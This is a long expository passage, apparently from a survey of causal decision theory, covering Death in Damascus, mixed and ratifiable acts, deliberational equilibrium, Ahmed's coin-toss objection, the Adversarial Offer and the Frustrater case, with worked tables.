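Gibbard shows that the puzzle can arise without a predictor. In his example, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke. If a person smokes, that is a sign that smoking is dangerous for him, and if he refrains, that is a sign that it would have been safe. Suppose the higher the probability of smoking a person gives himself, the likelier he is to have the gene. At some probability, smoking and refraining look equally good, and only that probability is stable. Gibbard has no satisfying account of why a person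 should adopt it, and he wonders whether any choice in such a case is ideally rational.

For games, he suggests that nobody may need to randomize. If Dick cannot tell whether Jane is the type who will do A or the type who will do B, his uncertainty can be what the equilibrium requires, even though Jane does A for certain. Similarly, if 55% of the men Death visits stay and 45% flee, and Death cannot tell them apart, each man can choose a city without using a chance device. This works only while the types stay hidden, and a predictor who can copy a program and run it will soon learn which type it is.

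Harper's maxim forbids the man to stay or flee outright, but by his own estimate he loses nothing by breaking this rule. He had a better reason to follow the device before Death made up the book, because the policy Death forecasts includes any tendency to ignore the device. If he always finds an excuse to stay, his policy is to stay, even if he carries a coin. A designer can remove the temptation to ignore the device by building a program that acts on the result without reconsidering it.

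Suppose the man tosses and the result is "flee". If Death made his own independent draw, the result is no evidence of where Death is, so the man's p is still 0.55, both cities are still worth 4.5, and he has no reason to toss again. But if Death foresaw the result, p falls to about 0.01 and staying looks worth 9.9. Zollman likewise says that the man can be content with the result if the oracle could read his mind only before the toss, but will want another coin if it also foresaw what he would do after seeing the result. Zollman concludes that the man tosses because it keeps someone else from predicting him. His own uncertainty contributes nothing, and he would be equally happy to go to Aleppo for certain if he could do so unpredictably.

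Reconsidering does harm when the act takes time. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses another case of Richter's, in which the man starts between the two cities, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still in the desert. He walks toward one city until he starts to expect Death there, turns back, and repeats this until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He spends four extra hours in the desert, hungry and thirsty, and can know in advance that he will. Tossing a coin would spare him this only if he believed that Death had not foreseen the result. Otherwise, each step toward the city he got from the toss would give him a new reason to turn back.

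### When randomizing is impossible or punished

The man may not have a suitable device, or using one may be worse than choosing a city himself. Armendt describes a case, taken from an earlier paper by Weirich, in which Death knows when a man has randomized, abandons the appointment and hunts him down wherever he is. In the travel-cost problem, a man who stays with probability 0.55 would then be certain to die and would pay the fare 45% of the time, so the mixed act is worth −0.45. If he chooses a city himself, the better-looking option is worth at least 4.5 by the causal calculation, for any value of p. The mixed act therefore fails the ratifiability test, and staying and fleeing still fail it too.

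Schwarz describes a version that also punishes indecision. Death predicts the man's choice correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister is watching and will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. He has a 40% chance of living if he chooses either city and no chance if he remains unsure. He should apparently pick a city, although neither choice is ratifiable.

Harper calls problems without any ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and accepts that causal theory can't be used to choose an act in them. Weirich thinks some choices in these problems are plainly rational and that a complete theory should identify them. Schwarz's example supports Weirich, because picking a city is clearly better than being struck down. Harper's maxim forbids both cities, so it can't explain why picking one is better.

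Armendt warns more generally that adding options to a decision problem and solving the result may not solve the original. He grants that forbidding or punishing mixed acts is a restrictive condition imposed from outside, but he thinks the restricted problem still deserves an answer. Meacham develops the objection. In the original story, the man has two options and almost no chance of living, whereas a coin that Death cannot foresee gives him infinitely many options and an even chance. The coin would obviously help him, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice by saying that an omniscient agent wouldn't need it.

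Meacham accepts a weaker defense, that a bad result would not count against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without mixed acts. Causalists cannot use this defense in Death in Damascus, because evidential theory is stable there even without a coin.

Meacham also doubts that people usually have the devices they would need. This is less convincing, since most people can find a coin. But the man may not have a coin whose result Death cannot foresee, and the story leaves this open. Harper's solution is therefore best read as an answer to the version of the problem in which the man has such a coin.

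### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) turns the coin into an argument against causal theory. Travel is free again, and a merchant offers to toss a fair coin for the man, for a fee. If it lands heads, the man goes to Aleppo, and if it lands tails, he stays in Damascus. Death can foresee whether the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's calculation with four states, one for each combination of Death's location and the coin's result. With a fee of 1, the values are:

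| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for the toss | −1 | 9 | 9 | −1 |

The toss is worth 5 − 1 = 4 wherever Death is. As before, going to Aleppo is worth 10p and staying is worth 10(1 − p). These values add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. So whatever the man believes about where Death is, the causalist rates one of the cities above the toss and refuses the merchant's offer. The same is true for any fee above zero. Adding the travel cost doesn't change this, because the toss is then worth 4.5 minus the fee, while the better city is always worth at least 4.5.

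But a man who chooses a city himself almost always dies. If Death foresees his choice 99% of the time, his expected value is 0.1, compared with 4 if he pays. Ahmed concludes that paying is the only rational choice and that causal decision theory is false. Soares and Levinstein, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also treat the case as a counterexample. They think it shows that causalists use too limited a set of hypotheses about what depends on an agent's choice, and they use it to motivate functional decision theory.

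Schwarz (2017), in a reply also called *Dicing with death*, objects that the argument ignores how the man wavers as he deliberates. He seems able to come to rest only when he is evenly divided between the cities and sure that he won't pay. Something other than deliberation then has to break the tie. How the causalist fares depends on whether Death can foresee this tie-break. With a fee of 1, the average results are:

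| What Death can foresee | Causalist, left undecided | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4 |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causalist does better in the first two cases, and the evidentialist does better in the third, which is the case Ahmed's argument depends on. The comparison is a little unfair to the evidentialist, because she would also score 5 in the first two cases if she could decide to leave the matter unsettled.

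Schwarz then argues that causal theory doesn't recommend indecision in the third case. Since Death foresees how the tie will break, a man who remains undecided can be sure he will die. Choosing a city outright looks better to him, because he gives each city an even chance of being safe. But he can't settle on a city either, for the usual reason. If he is certain he will pay for the toss, he again gives Death an even chance of being in either city, so going straight to Aleppo is worth 5 and paying is worth 4. Neither indecision nor any choice is stable, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward".

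To make it less awkward, he supposes that the fee is the man's arms. A man who is sure he will give up his arms for the toss believes that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of living and let him keep them. Schwarz suspects that people favor the toss because they assume one of the three options must be rational and can see that the two cities aren't. But if no option is rational, ruling out the cities doesn't support the toss.

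This reply defeats the charge that under causal theory the man should go to meet Death. But it leaves open what he should do instead, and Schwarz allows that a further rule may be needed to choose among unstable options. He suggests comparing what each option is worth to a man who has settled on it, which makes the toss best. Evidentialists rank the three options by the same measure, so the suggestion yields the verdict Ahmed wanted. It also makes the toss best at any fee below 4.9, so Schwarz's example of the arms is a problem for it too.

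Lu starts with a simpler reply, that the man can randomize for free. He can leave the matter undecided, as Harper suggested, or toss the penny he would have paid the merchant. If Death cannot foresee the result, randomizing this way is worth 5, and the man is right not to pay. Ahmed must therefore assume either that the man cannot randomize by himself or that Death would foresee the result if he did.

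Lu doubts that any account of Death's powers fits the second assumption. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behavior, but the man has never been in such a situation. Or Death might simulate the man's reasoning, but the simulation would end in the same even division between the cities. Lu thinks it could go no further, because the final act looks random even to the man.

That last step doesn't follow. A process can look random to the person who goes through it and still be predictable to someone else. For example, a predictor with a copy of a program and its seed could foresee how the program breaks ties, but not how a physical coin outside the program will land. Ahmed's story requires a predictor like this. Lu's doubts apply more strongly to a human, who is much harder to copy.

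Lu's final reply accepts the story and defends the refusal to pay with two examples of penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties reads the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar. He should use it, because it takes away the information the goalkeeper relies on. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is useless here because it can no longer affect the goalkeeper. He suggests that people favor Ahmed's coin because they confuse the second situation with the first.

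Even in the second situation, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time, and those who choose a side about 1% of the time. Lu accepts that causalists will do badly and blames the situation, as causalists do in Newcomb's problem. But in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did, and Lu acknowledges that causalists can't argue this way here. With a fee of 1, going to Aleppo is better than the toss only if p is above 0.4, and staying is better only if p is below 0.6. The man knows that one of the cities is better than the toss, but as soon as he settles on either, he stops believing that it is better. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can therefore consistently think that the man should pay for the toss.

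### What the predictor must not foresee

Whether randomizing helps depends on what the predictor knows. The table shows what a man in the travel-cost problem can expect once he settles on a policy. The act predictor is right 99% of the time, and the other predictors know his probabilities exactly.

| Predictor | Always stay | Stay with probability 0.55 | Toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling predictor | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
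| Threshold predictor | 0 | 4.05 | 4.5 |
| Act predictor | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.4 |

Randomizing helps against a threshold predictor even though no mixed act is ratifiable. If the man stays with a probability above one half, Death is certain to be in Damascus, and the man would do better to flee, which is worth 9. If the probability is below one half, Death is certain to be in Aleppo, and the man would do better to stay, which is worth 10. At exactly one half, Death follows a fixed rule for ties and is certain to be in one city, so the man would rather be in the other. A man who insists on a ratifiable act would therefore have to reject a coin toss worth 4.5.

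Against an act predictor, randomizing makes matters worse, because the man sometimes pays the fare and his chance of living doesn't improve. Averaging the causal values of staying and fleeing hides this, giving about 4.5 for a policy of staying with probability 0.55. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) explains the mistake with a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But a person who must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog is certain to lose. Averaging the two fair bets gives $0, but the true value is −$100. The average is misleading whenever what selects the bet is connected with what decides it. In the same way, an act predictor's forecast is connected with the draw that selects the man's city. When the man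 takes this into account, the mixed act is worth less than either pure act appears to be, so it isn't ratifiable.

Suppose the man is sure that Death knows his probabilities but unsure whether Death also foresees the draw. Staying with probability 0.55 is worth −0.45 if Death foresees the draw and 4.5 if not. Always staying is worth 0 in either case. If the man judges each policy by its expected value given that he adopts it, he should randomize unless he is more than about 91% sure that Death foresees the draw.

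Whether a program can make itself unpredictable by choosing at random depends on where its random numbers come from. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls jump and each lands on one foot. One player wants the feet to match and the other wants them to differ. Each robot can read the other's program, but at least one must be too slow to predict the other in time. If both could, one would make the feet match and the other would make them differ, which cannot both happen. Calculated numbers that only look random would protect a robot from a slow opponent, but a powerful enough observer could work them out. Against such an observer, the robot would have to hide the calculation or use a source of chance that the observer cannot reproduce.

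## Deliberating until beliefs settle

A man who has no coin, or whose coin toss Death can foresee, must still end up in one city or the other. As he leans toward Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, so going there looks worse. In 1982 Skyrms began to study this wavering as a process that follows rules, to find out where it leads. In the travel-cost problem, it can lead to a state of belief that further reflection doesn't change, which philosophers call a deliberational equilibrium. They disagree about whether an agent has to reach this state before acting and what the agent may do there.

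### One round at a time

In Skyrms's model, the man has a probability for each of his acts, which is how likely he thinks he is to do it once he has finished deliberating. Let q be his probability of staying and p his probability that Death will be in Damascus. In each round, he uses his current p to calculate the causal expected utility of staying and of fleeing. He then averages the two values, weighted by q and 1 − q, to find the expected utility of his situation as a whole. He raises the probability of an act that is worth more than this average and lowers the probability of one that is worth less. Because Death predicts him well, he then adjusts p to fit the new q and begins the next round.

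The man doesn't immediately become certain that he will do the act that currently looks better, because he knows he may still change his mind. The act's advantage only makes him more likely to do it in the end.

Many rules for adjusting the probabilities fit this description. Skyrms says that a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when the act is better than the average, and also raises the total probability of all such acts. Joyce uses a simple rule:

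new probability of an act = old probability × value of the act ÷ average value

The rule doesn't work with negative values, so Joyce sets the lowest utility to zero. The worst outcome in the travel-cost problem is worth −1, so every utility goes up by 1. Staying is then worth 11 − 10p and fleeing 10p, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Suppose the man trusts Death's forecasts so completely that he always sets p equal to q, and he begins 90% sure that he will stay. Staying is worth 2 and fleeing 9, so the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7. His new probability of staying is 0.9 × 2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.667. Further rounds give these results:

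| Rounds completed | Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.11 |
| 2 | 0.565 | 5.35 | 5.65 | 5.48 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 5.48 | 5.52 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

At 0.55 the two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to adjust further. If he begins only 10% sure that he will stay, he rises to the same point through 0.526 and 0.548. If he thinks Death is right 99% of the time instead of always, q settles at 0.551.

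Harper's ratifiable mixed act had the same probability of 0.55, and the value of 5.5 is 4.5 on the original scale, which also matches. But here 0.55 is only the man's forecast of what he will do, and he hasn't handed the choice to any device. (Khan gives the end point as a 0.474 probability of fleeing, instead of 0.45. That would be correct if a man who died in Aleppo got his fare back.)

### When beliefs don't settle

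Whether the man reaches 0.55 depends on how strongly he reacts to each comparison. Suppose he instead changes q by 0.1 for every unit by which one act beats the other. At q = 0.9, fleeing is ahead by 7, so q falls by 0.7 to 0.2. Staying is then ahead by 7, so q returns to 0.9, and it alternates between these two values forever. If he changes q by 0.08 per unit, he overshoots by less each time (0.9, 0.34, 0.68, 0.47, 0.60) and eventually settles at 0.55. At 0.02 per unit, he approaches 0.55 without overshooting.

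Armendt notes that a man who adjusts his beliefs continuously is sure to reach equilibrium in Death in Damascus without oscillating. If he adjusts them in separate rounds, he may oscillate, but he will still settle as long as the adjustments shrink suitably over time.

Joyce's rule has a different weakness. It multiplies the old probability, so an act with probability zero stays at zero however good it looks. A man who is certain he will stay never reconsiders, even though fleeing looks better by 9. If he has any doubt at all, he will reconsider. For example, if he begins 99.9% sure of staying, he is only 69% sure after three rounds. The speed of the process also depends on the number added to the utilities. Near the equilibrium, adding 1 removes about 90% of the remaining gap in each round, while adding 101 removes about 5%. The payoffs determine where he ends up, but his beliefs along the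 way depend on arbitrary features of the rule, which matters if he has to act before he finishes deliberating.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proves that an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. In the two-act case, fleeing is better when the man is sure he will stay, and staying is better when he is sure he will flee. If the difference between their values changes continuously as q goes from 1 to 0, it must be zero somewhere in between. For any finite number of acts and states, Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that if a round of deliberation changes probabilities continuously, it leaves at least one set of them unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent who starts with other probabilities will reach that set, and Armendt adds that with more than two options a stable equilibrium may not exist.

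The proof fails for a threshold predictor, who forecasts whichever act is more likely, because the better act jumps from staying to fleeing as q rises past one half. The two acts are never equally good, so the man's beliefs can't settle.

Arntzenius sets such cases aside because the laws of physics are plausibly continuous, in which case no physical system could respond to an infinitely small difference in someone's beliefs. This is a good reason to think an equilibrium exists, but it may not help an agent find one. Suppose an outsider looks at 1,000 logged runs of a program and predicts whichever act was more common. The chance that "stay" is the more common act varies continuously with the program's probability of staying, so an equilibrium exists, at a probability of about 0.502. But if that probability rises to 0.51, "stay" is the more common act nearly three-quarters of the time, and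 fleeing is worth about 6 while staying is worth less than 3. The program would have to control its own probability to within a few thousandths to remain near equilibrium.

### Joyce's argument from free information

Joyce argues that an agent should go through these rounds because she should consider any relevant information that is freely available before she acts. In an unstable problem, deliberation keeps producing such information. Each time the agent notices which act currently looks best, she learns something about what she is likely to do, and therefore about what the predictor or the common cause has already done.

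Joyce applies this to the Murder Lesion case, in which the lesion that makes Mary likely to shoot also spoils her aim. In his example, she initially assigns a 20% probability to having the lesion and 24% to shooting, and shooting looks better at first. Egan treated this initial evaluation as causal decision theory's final recommendation.

On Joyce's view, Mary has not yet finished deliberating. Shooting looks better to her, which raises the probability that she will shoot, and with it the probability that she has the lesion. The probability of the lesion keeps rising while it is below 0.25 and falls if it goes above 0.25, because refraining then looks better. The process stops only at 0.25, where shooting is worth 10 − 40 × 0.25 = 0, the same as refraining. If she uses Joyce's rule, she gets there slowly. The first round raises the probability of shooting only from 0.24 to 0.252, and by the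 end it is about 0.32.

Since the two acts are now equally good, Joyce holds that Mary may do either. This answers part of Egan's objection, because shooting is no longer the better act under causal theory once Mary has used everything she can learn. It won't satisfy someone who is sure that shooting is wrong, since Joyce still permits it.

Armendt accepts that agents often have good reason to gather free information, but regards the requirement to do so as an addition to causal theory. The requirement also doesn't apply when further thinking has a downside. If an offer might expire or the agent has better things to do, it can be rational to act before reaching equilibrium. Joyce would agree if the downside were large enough. The two therefore differ mainly about an agent who could easily keep thinking but acts anyway.

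### Three views of the final choice

Arntzenius has a different reason for requiring equilibrium. He holds that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision, and calls this "Piaf's maxim" after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". To support it, he imagines a friend who shares all your values and initial beliefs but has learned something you don't know. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what it is and may only advise you on what to do. You should surely take the friend's advice, and you should trust your future self in the same way if she will know more than you do now.

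A person who violates the maxim may also lose money. Suppose you will get orange juice the day after tomorrow and would pay 10 cents today to have coffee instead, but you know that tomorrow you will pay another 10 cents to change the order back. You might avoid the loss by declining the first switch, but Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable changes of preference worrying. He dismisses the common complaint that causalists end up with less money in Newcomb's problem. But he regards instability as a real problem for their theory, because in unstable cases a causalist who settles on either act will immediately regret it.

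Arntzenius's solution is to let the agent make a mixed decision, by which he means ending rational deliberation with particular probabilities for one's own acts. He prefers this reading to one in which the agent sets a chance device, because people rarely have a suitable device, and a person who had one would face a different problem with infinitely many options. In his version of Egan's psychopath button, the agent ends deliberation with a 1 in 11 probability of pressing it. An ideally rational agent wouldn't need to work through the rounds of deliberation, because such an agent would always be in equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the agent should be in one with the highest expected utility.

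Arntzenius admits that this makes decision theory odd. The theory now determines how confident agents should be that they will do each act, but no longer which acts are rational. In the travel-cost problem, a man who wants to know whether to buy a camel learns only that he should be 45% confident that he will buy one.

Armendt, who lets the man act on whatever beliefs he has when he stops deliberating, requires neither equilibrium nor further thought. The three views give these answers in the travel-cost problem:

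| | Man who could go on thinking, with p at 0.7 | Man who has settled, with p at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius | His beliefs are not yet rational | He acts with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Joyce | He should go on deliberating | He may stay or flee |
| Armendt | If he acts now, he should flee | He may stay or flee |

Armendt thinks the disagreement makes little practical difference. Finding the exact equilibrium of a complicated problem can be very hard, and people can't be expected to do the mathematics each time. But after a step or two, an agent can often see that deliberation will end in a tie. Armendt advises the agent to "just pick" at that point, and he argues that all three views can endorse this advice. When there are many options, the agent may first have to exclude those that are worse than the rest at equilibrium.

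The advice fits Joyce's view better than Armendt's own. A man who picks while p is still 0.7 may end up staying, even though fleeing is better by his current beliefs. Picking makes sense for him only if he gives more weight to the beliefs he would have at equilibrium than to the ones he has now, and Armendt says he doesn't have to.

Arntzenius's position has a different difficulty, because being in equilibrium removes the man's regret only until he learns where he is going. If Death is an act predictor, a man who finds himself on the road to Aleppo will wish he had stayed, just as he would if he had followed a coin whose result Death foresaw. He could have foreseen that he would regret either act.

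Plommer directs his objection about averaging at this proposal and a similar one by David Wallace, because the average of the two acts' causal values overstates what the man can expect against an act predictor. Plommer tentatively defends Joyce's proposal instead, since it permits either pure act and doesn't need to give the mixture a value of its own. But Joyce's proposal still relies on the pure acts' causal values, which are equally far from what the man can expect to receive.

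### Deliberation for evidentialists

Evidentialists can deliberate in rounds too, and some have hoped that this would bring them into agreement with causalists. The idea goes back to Ellery Eells, who argued in the early 1980s that whatever allows a predictor to foresee a rational agent's act must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who fully knows her own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. Philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle", after an imaginary tickle in the little finger from which an agent could learn whether the million dollars was in the box, so that she would learn nothing further from her choice.

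Eells didn't explain in detail how an agent would come to have this knowledge. Skyrms's model provides a way, but he found that it does not reliably lead evidentialists to the causal answer. In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist who starts out undecided ends up most likely to take one box, with some probability of taking both.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), the agent still adjusts the probabilities of her acts, but she also learns more about her own reasons. As she does, the probability of each state given one act moves closer to its probability given the other. When the two are equal, her act is no longer evidence about the state, and evidential and causal expected utility are the same.

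In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher evidential value only if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because a thousand dollars is a thousandth of a million. Deliberation shrinks this difference to zero, so the evidentialist eventually takes both boxes, whatever beliefs she started with.

Khan applied Huttegger's model to the travel-cost problem and found that it doesn't lead to one answer there. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man stays, and b the probability that Death is there if he flees. The evidential value of staying is 10a and that of fleeing is 9 − 10b. They are equal when

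a + b = 0.9

The comparison now depends on the sum of the two probabilities, and bringing a and b closer together doesn't determine their sum. In a version of the process that Khan considers plausible, a and b meet at their average, which leaves the sum unchanged. The man therefore stays if the sum starts above 0.9 and flees if it starts below. If it is exactly 0.9, he ends with the same probability of fleeing he began with.

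Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about both cities. Then a is 0.01, b is 0.99, and the sum is 1, so the man stays. If Death is right 99% of the time about men who stay but only 80% about men who flee, the sum is 0.81 and the man flees. Other versions of the process allow the sum to change, but they end at the causalist's mixture only if the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan finds nothing in the model to justify those speeds and concludes that any agreement reached this way would be forced.

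The man in the first example also has to disregard Death's reliability as a predictor. He ends up certain that he will stay, yet he puts the probability that Death is in Damascus at one half. If he still believes that Death nearly always foresees men's choices correctly, that probability should be close to 1. Huttegger says that evidential and causal theory can still disagree when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent, so he doesn't claim that deliberation always removes the connection between acts and states. For instance, the agent may think the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. A program may be in this position if its predictor has both its code and its random seed.

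### The Adversarial Offer

If an agent at equilibrium may pick any of the tied acts, somebody who can predict the pick may profit from it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no chance device that she can't predict.

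If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. His expected gain is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidentialist therefore keeps her money. The causalist reasons from his present beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would take neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would take it, so the chance that it is full is p₀ + p₂. The chance that box 2 is full is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a chance of one half or more. For the causalist, that box is worth at least

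0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He buys it, and the seller makes an average profit of 25 cents. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with her that the box is probably empty.

Deliberating longer doesn't help him. The better box always looks at least 50 cents better than declining, so declining can never be among the tied options at equilibrium. A buyer who starts with some probability of choosing each option and follows Skyrms's model to equilibrium ends up equally likely to choose either box. Joyce and Armendt would let him pick either one. Armendt's advice to exclude options that look worse at equilibrium rules out declining, the only option that avoids the expected loss.

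Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to declining on Tuesday. He knows that he will follow causal theory and buy a box, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other uncertain event, so he expects to lose 25 cents and pays the 20 cents instead. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. An evidentialist who knew that she would become a causalist overnight would also pay, so the loss comes from what causal theory recommends on Tuesday.

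### The survival ticket

Yudkowsky put a similar problem to Joyce in conversation, this time based on Death in Damascus. Along with choosing a city, the man may buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. He makes both choices at once, so he has four options. Suppose travel is free and he has deliberated until he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Whichever city he picks, buying the ticket seems to gain him 0.5 × $11 − $1 = $4.50 on average, so he buys it. But if Death foresees his pick 99% of the time, buying it actually loses him 89 cents on average (0.01 × $11 − $1). Once he knows where he is going, he will see that the ticket is worth only 11 cents, and the vendor can buy it back at that price.

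If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the ticket makes surviving more valuable compared with the cost of the journey. This lowers the equilibrium value of p from 0.55 to about 0.524, but he still buys the ticket despite the fare.

At equilibrium, the man correctly believes he has a 1% chance of surviving, because he knows that Death will probably have foreseen whatever he picks. But he values the ticket as if the chance were 50%, because he is choosing the city at the same time, and the causal calculation holds Death's location fixed while he considers each city. If the vendor offered him the ticket before he had to choose a city, he would treat that later choice as one more uncertain fact and refuse. Whether he buys therefore depends on whether he makes the two choices together or separately, much as the buyer of the boxes judges his purchase differently on Monday and on Tuesday.

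If Death were a sampling predictor, the man really would survive half the time, and the ticket would be a bargain. He overestimates his chance of survival only when Death can foresee how he breaks the tie. The causalist in Ahmed's story refused to pay for a coin toss because of the same overestimate.

### What causalists can reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that these schemes work even if the seller predicts the causalist only slightly better than by guessing. This weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causalist well enough. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in a box instead of $3. By his own reasoning, the causalist then expects to gain at least 12.5 cents from buying the better box, but on average he loses 10 cents. People are often this predictable, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors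 had won 61% more often than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Anyone who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can fully predict it, and it would be strange to conclude that such a program can't follow causal theory.

The buyer could toss a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, and gain 50 cents on average. But ordinary causal theory never requires him to, and the seller can discourage it by emptying both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin. Randomizing then costs him a dollar, so he goes back to choosing a box himself.

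Causalists also can't easily dismiss the Adversarial Offer as too strange a situation for their theory, because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which they use to show the theory's advantages. And someone who designs a predictable program still needs a theory that covers such situations.

A bolder reply is to defend buying a box, since at least one contains $3 and a buyer who declines passes it up. But this defense is weaker than the one causalists give in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever they contain. In the Adversarial Offer, three times out of four the buyer would have done better to decline, even with the contents of the boxes held fixed. He knows that at least one box is a good buy, but his choosing a box is evidence that it is empty.

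Causalists also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, as they do here between Monday and Tuesday. Before the predictor examines them, they would pay to commit themselves to taking one box, and afterward they take both. They can explain the difference, because only the earlier commitment could influence the prediction. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller has made her prediction before either choice, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change. The buyer just views a choice differently when he comes to make it. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that philosophers haven't settled how much such sequences of choices reveal about a theory, but even the single offer costs the causalist money on average.

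Other replies change the theory, for example by requiring the agent to choose a ratifiable option, meaning one that still looks best once he has decided on it. This doesn't help a buyer who has no unpredictable coin, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he decides to buy one box, he thinks the other is probably full, and if he decides to decline, he thinks both are.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find it more promising to let the buyer hold several probability distributions at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. He then values each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is worth −$0.25 and declining is worth $0, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better on every distribution. However, he violates a principle that some philosophers consider part of rationality, that an agent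 should always accept at least one of two complementary bets. In the travel-cost problem, a man who allows p to be anything from 0.01 to 0.99 values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, as an evidentialist does, so he stays in Damascus.

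## Ranking options that are all unstable

Suppose Death can predict the outcome of any coin the man could flip. Staying and fleeing both fail the ratifiability test, and further deliberation only makes them look equally good. He may still feel that paying a fare to die in Aleppo is worse than dying at home for free. Several philosophers have proposed rules for ranking unstable options that would support this judgment. A case with three options shows why causal decision theory seems to need such a rule.

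### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, imagine an agent who may take one of two closed boxes or an envelope. The envelope contains $40. The boxes contain $100 between them, and yesterday a reliable predictor called the Frustrater divided that money so as to thwart her:

| | Frustrater foresaw box A | Frustrater foresaw box B | Frustrater foresaw the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
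| Take box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

She cannot randomize, or else the Frustrater severely punishes anyone who tries.

The values of the two boxes add up to $100 in every column, so their causal expected utilities also add up to $100, whatever she believes. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to her, so a causalist never takes the $40 envelope. But suppose the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and its errors are split evenly between the other two options. Someone who takes box A then gets 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50 on average, which is $32.50 less than she would get from the envelope.

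Spencer and Wells hold that she is rationally required to take the envelope. They also think she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they have to explain why being poorer counts against the causalist only in the Frustrater case. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer because they nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always choose in a room that contains a thousand. Everyone who faces the Frustrater chooses in a room that contains $140, so the difference in their winnings comes from what they take.

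Spencer and Wells's deeper explanation is that a quantity can guide an agent's choice only if she can know which option she will choose and that this option maximizes the quantity. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can know that she will take both and that doing so maximizes causal expected utility. Someone facing the Frustrater can't have both kinds of knowledge, because once she is confident of taking any one option, another looks better. Spencer and Wells conclude that an agent has to maximize causal expected utility only when it can guide her.

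They also give an everyday case with the same structure. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. Commuters think alike, so if she picks a highway, the other one is probably faster. Taking the ferry seems sensible, but if the delays have the right sizes, a causalist will always rate one of the highways above it.

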